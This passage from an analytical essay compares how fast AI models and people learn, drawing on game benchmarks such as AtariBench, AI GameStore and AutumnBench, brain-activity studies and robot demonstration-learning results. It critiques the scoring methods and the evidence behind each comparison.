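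Reading about video games doesn't make a model good at fast-paced ones. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 30 seconds of Atari play. Programs trained on the specific game being played came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. This compares skill rather than learning speed, because the specialised programs had already finished practising.

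### Games built around human knowledge

Togelius and his colleagues extend the point about familiar clues to games in general. Popular Science quotes them as writing that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". People have spent years handling objects before their first game. A model may learn to jump from one block to another in Minecraft without any concept of what jumping is.

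Popular Science compares 37 hours of continuous play by a curiosity-driven program with less than 10 hours for a person learning new mechanics. The 37 hours represent 4 million inputs, the same number as in Dubey's small game. If the figure comes from that game, the correct human time is about one minute, and the magazine greatly understates the difference in speed. The result is also from 2018, for a program with no prior knowledge, so it doesn't describe current agents.

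The argument explains why people pick up new games so quickly. It also makes those wins weaker evidence that people are better learners, because common sense gives them a head start, just as years of seeing and moving help a teenager learn to drive.

Togelius has nevertheless long supported testing AI with games. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he called general video game playing the ideal testbed for artificial general intelligence.

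### Comparing play with brain activity

*From Interaction to Abstraction*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested whether machines learn games the way people do. It compared records of people learning games inside a brain scanner with several learning programs and a large reasoning model. The reasoning model's behaviour was the closest to people's while they were discovering how a game worked.

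The researchers also used the numbers inside each system as it processed the games to predict activity in the players' brains. In regions that earlier work had linked to building theories, the reasoning model's numbers predicted activity about ten times as well as those of the learning programs.

*Reason to Play* (2026), which appears to report the same project in more detail, describes 32 adults who each learned six games, and tests eight reasoning models. The trained models predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as networks of the same design with random weights, so most of their success came from training. But if their advantage over the learning programs really is about tenfold, even the untrained networks did slightly better than those programs, and some of the advantage must come from the size or design of the network.

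Better prediction doesn't prove that a model and a brain use the same method, because two systems that both keep track of where the key is will have something in common even if their methods differ. The brain evidence also doesn't measure learning speed, but it does make the old contrast between people who learn fast and programs that learn slowly look less relevant to reasoning models.

### A hundred games from the app stores

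*AI GameStore* is the broadest direct comparison on games that people chose to play. It started from Apple App Store and Steam games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5. One language model selected 100 that would work as short games with a score, and another wrote simplified versions, which people played and helped to correct.

In the experiment, 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models had the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next moves. The models could keep notes.

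The best model scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100. That doesn't mean it was typically a twelfth as good as a person. The researchers raised any score below 1 to 1 and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the hundredth root, so near-total failures weigh heavily. A model that scored 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35 would get

25^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.1

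although its ordinary average would be 16.6. The real results have roughly this shape. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually scored 10 to 30 on the rest.

Choosing a second of moves in advance is a handicap in an action game. The researchers checked for this by looking at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles, and found much the same gap. The models had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. The models also took more than 12 times as much actual time as people, so they couldn't have kept up without the pauses.

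All seven models date from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 from below 1% to nearly 100%, so a score of 8.5 is probably far too low for the best agents now. The study gives no score for Claude Opus 5 or Astra. Two minutes is also only long enough to measure a player's first attempts at a game.

### Exploring without a goal

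*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, which uses newly invented worlds instead of adapted games. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of sandcastles and growing plants. A player first explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal or score. They then take one of three tests: choosing what belongs in a hidden part of the picture, noticing when a rule has changed, or reaching a given arrangement of objects. Because players don't know the exact question while they explore, they have to learn how the world works in general.

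The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and report that people did better in every world and on every type of test. But the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's results, while each model had a single attempt. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human score is full marks if just five of the 20 solved it. The researchers chose the high percentile because many online participants make little effort. That is a real problem, but paying for correct answers would have been a better solution. People may still have an advantage, but its size is uncertain.

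The records of how people and models explored don't depend on that percentile. About a quarter of people's distinct actions were resets, which return the world to its starting state, or deliberate waits. The share was below 7% for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4 never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a scientist repeats an experiment with one thing changed. Models did this much less, and they often kept to a rule they had learned even when the test contradicted it.

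More computation helped in only 25 of the worlds. The models did better in the 17 worlds where the same action could have different results than in the predictable ones. This difference can't be tested with ARC-AGI-3, because all its games are predictable. These models are now old. In the recordings of ARC-AGI-3 play that Liu and colleagues analysed in 2026, agents with harnesses recognised rules after fewer actions than people did.

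### Agents playing commercial games

According to OpenAI, by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, beaten the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer, and completed the first stages of Baba Is You, where the player changes the rules by moving words around. The academic Ethan Mollick also recorded it beating a random daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

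The last of these is the most relevant, but a game newer than the model can still be familiar. A sequel has much in common with the original, and players have written a great deal about the original.

A recording of one victory isn't enough for a comparison because it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much the run cost or how long a person new to the game would have taken. All four games also let the player think for as long as they like, so they don't test real-time play. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, is closer to that. Popular Science reports that it can play some games it wasn't trained on, but this doesn't measure how fast it learns.

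### Robots

A robot has to handle unfamiliar scenes and moving objects, and outside a simulation it can't practise at hundreds of times normal speed. Developers therefore usually start by training it on demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through the task.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported on Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robot arms using images and instructions. For each of eight short tasks, its developers trained it further on at most 100 demonstrations, which together took between 15 minutes and an hour to record. The robot then succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of the eight tasks.

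Researchers at Imperial College London needed far fewer demonstrations. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), they taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from as little as one demonstration each, using less than 24 hours of a demonstrator's time. Their system finds the stored demonstration that best matches the new situation, lines the hand up with the object and then repeats the recorded movement. It is efficient partly because the researchers chose to divide every task into these steps, much as EMPA's speed came from its built-in assumptions.

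In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes absent from its training data. The model controlled a two-armed robot on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The robot did better in new homes when the training data included more homes, and with about 100 it came close to a version trained on the test locations. The chores were already familiar to the robot, so this is evidence that it can generalise to new places, not that it can learn new chores.

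None of these three studies had people learn the same tasks under the same conditions, so they can't show whether robots learn faster or slower than people.
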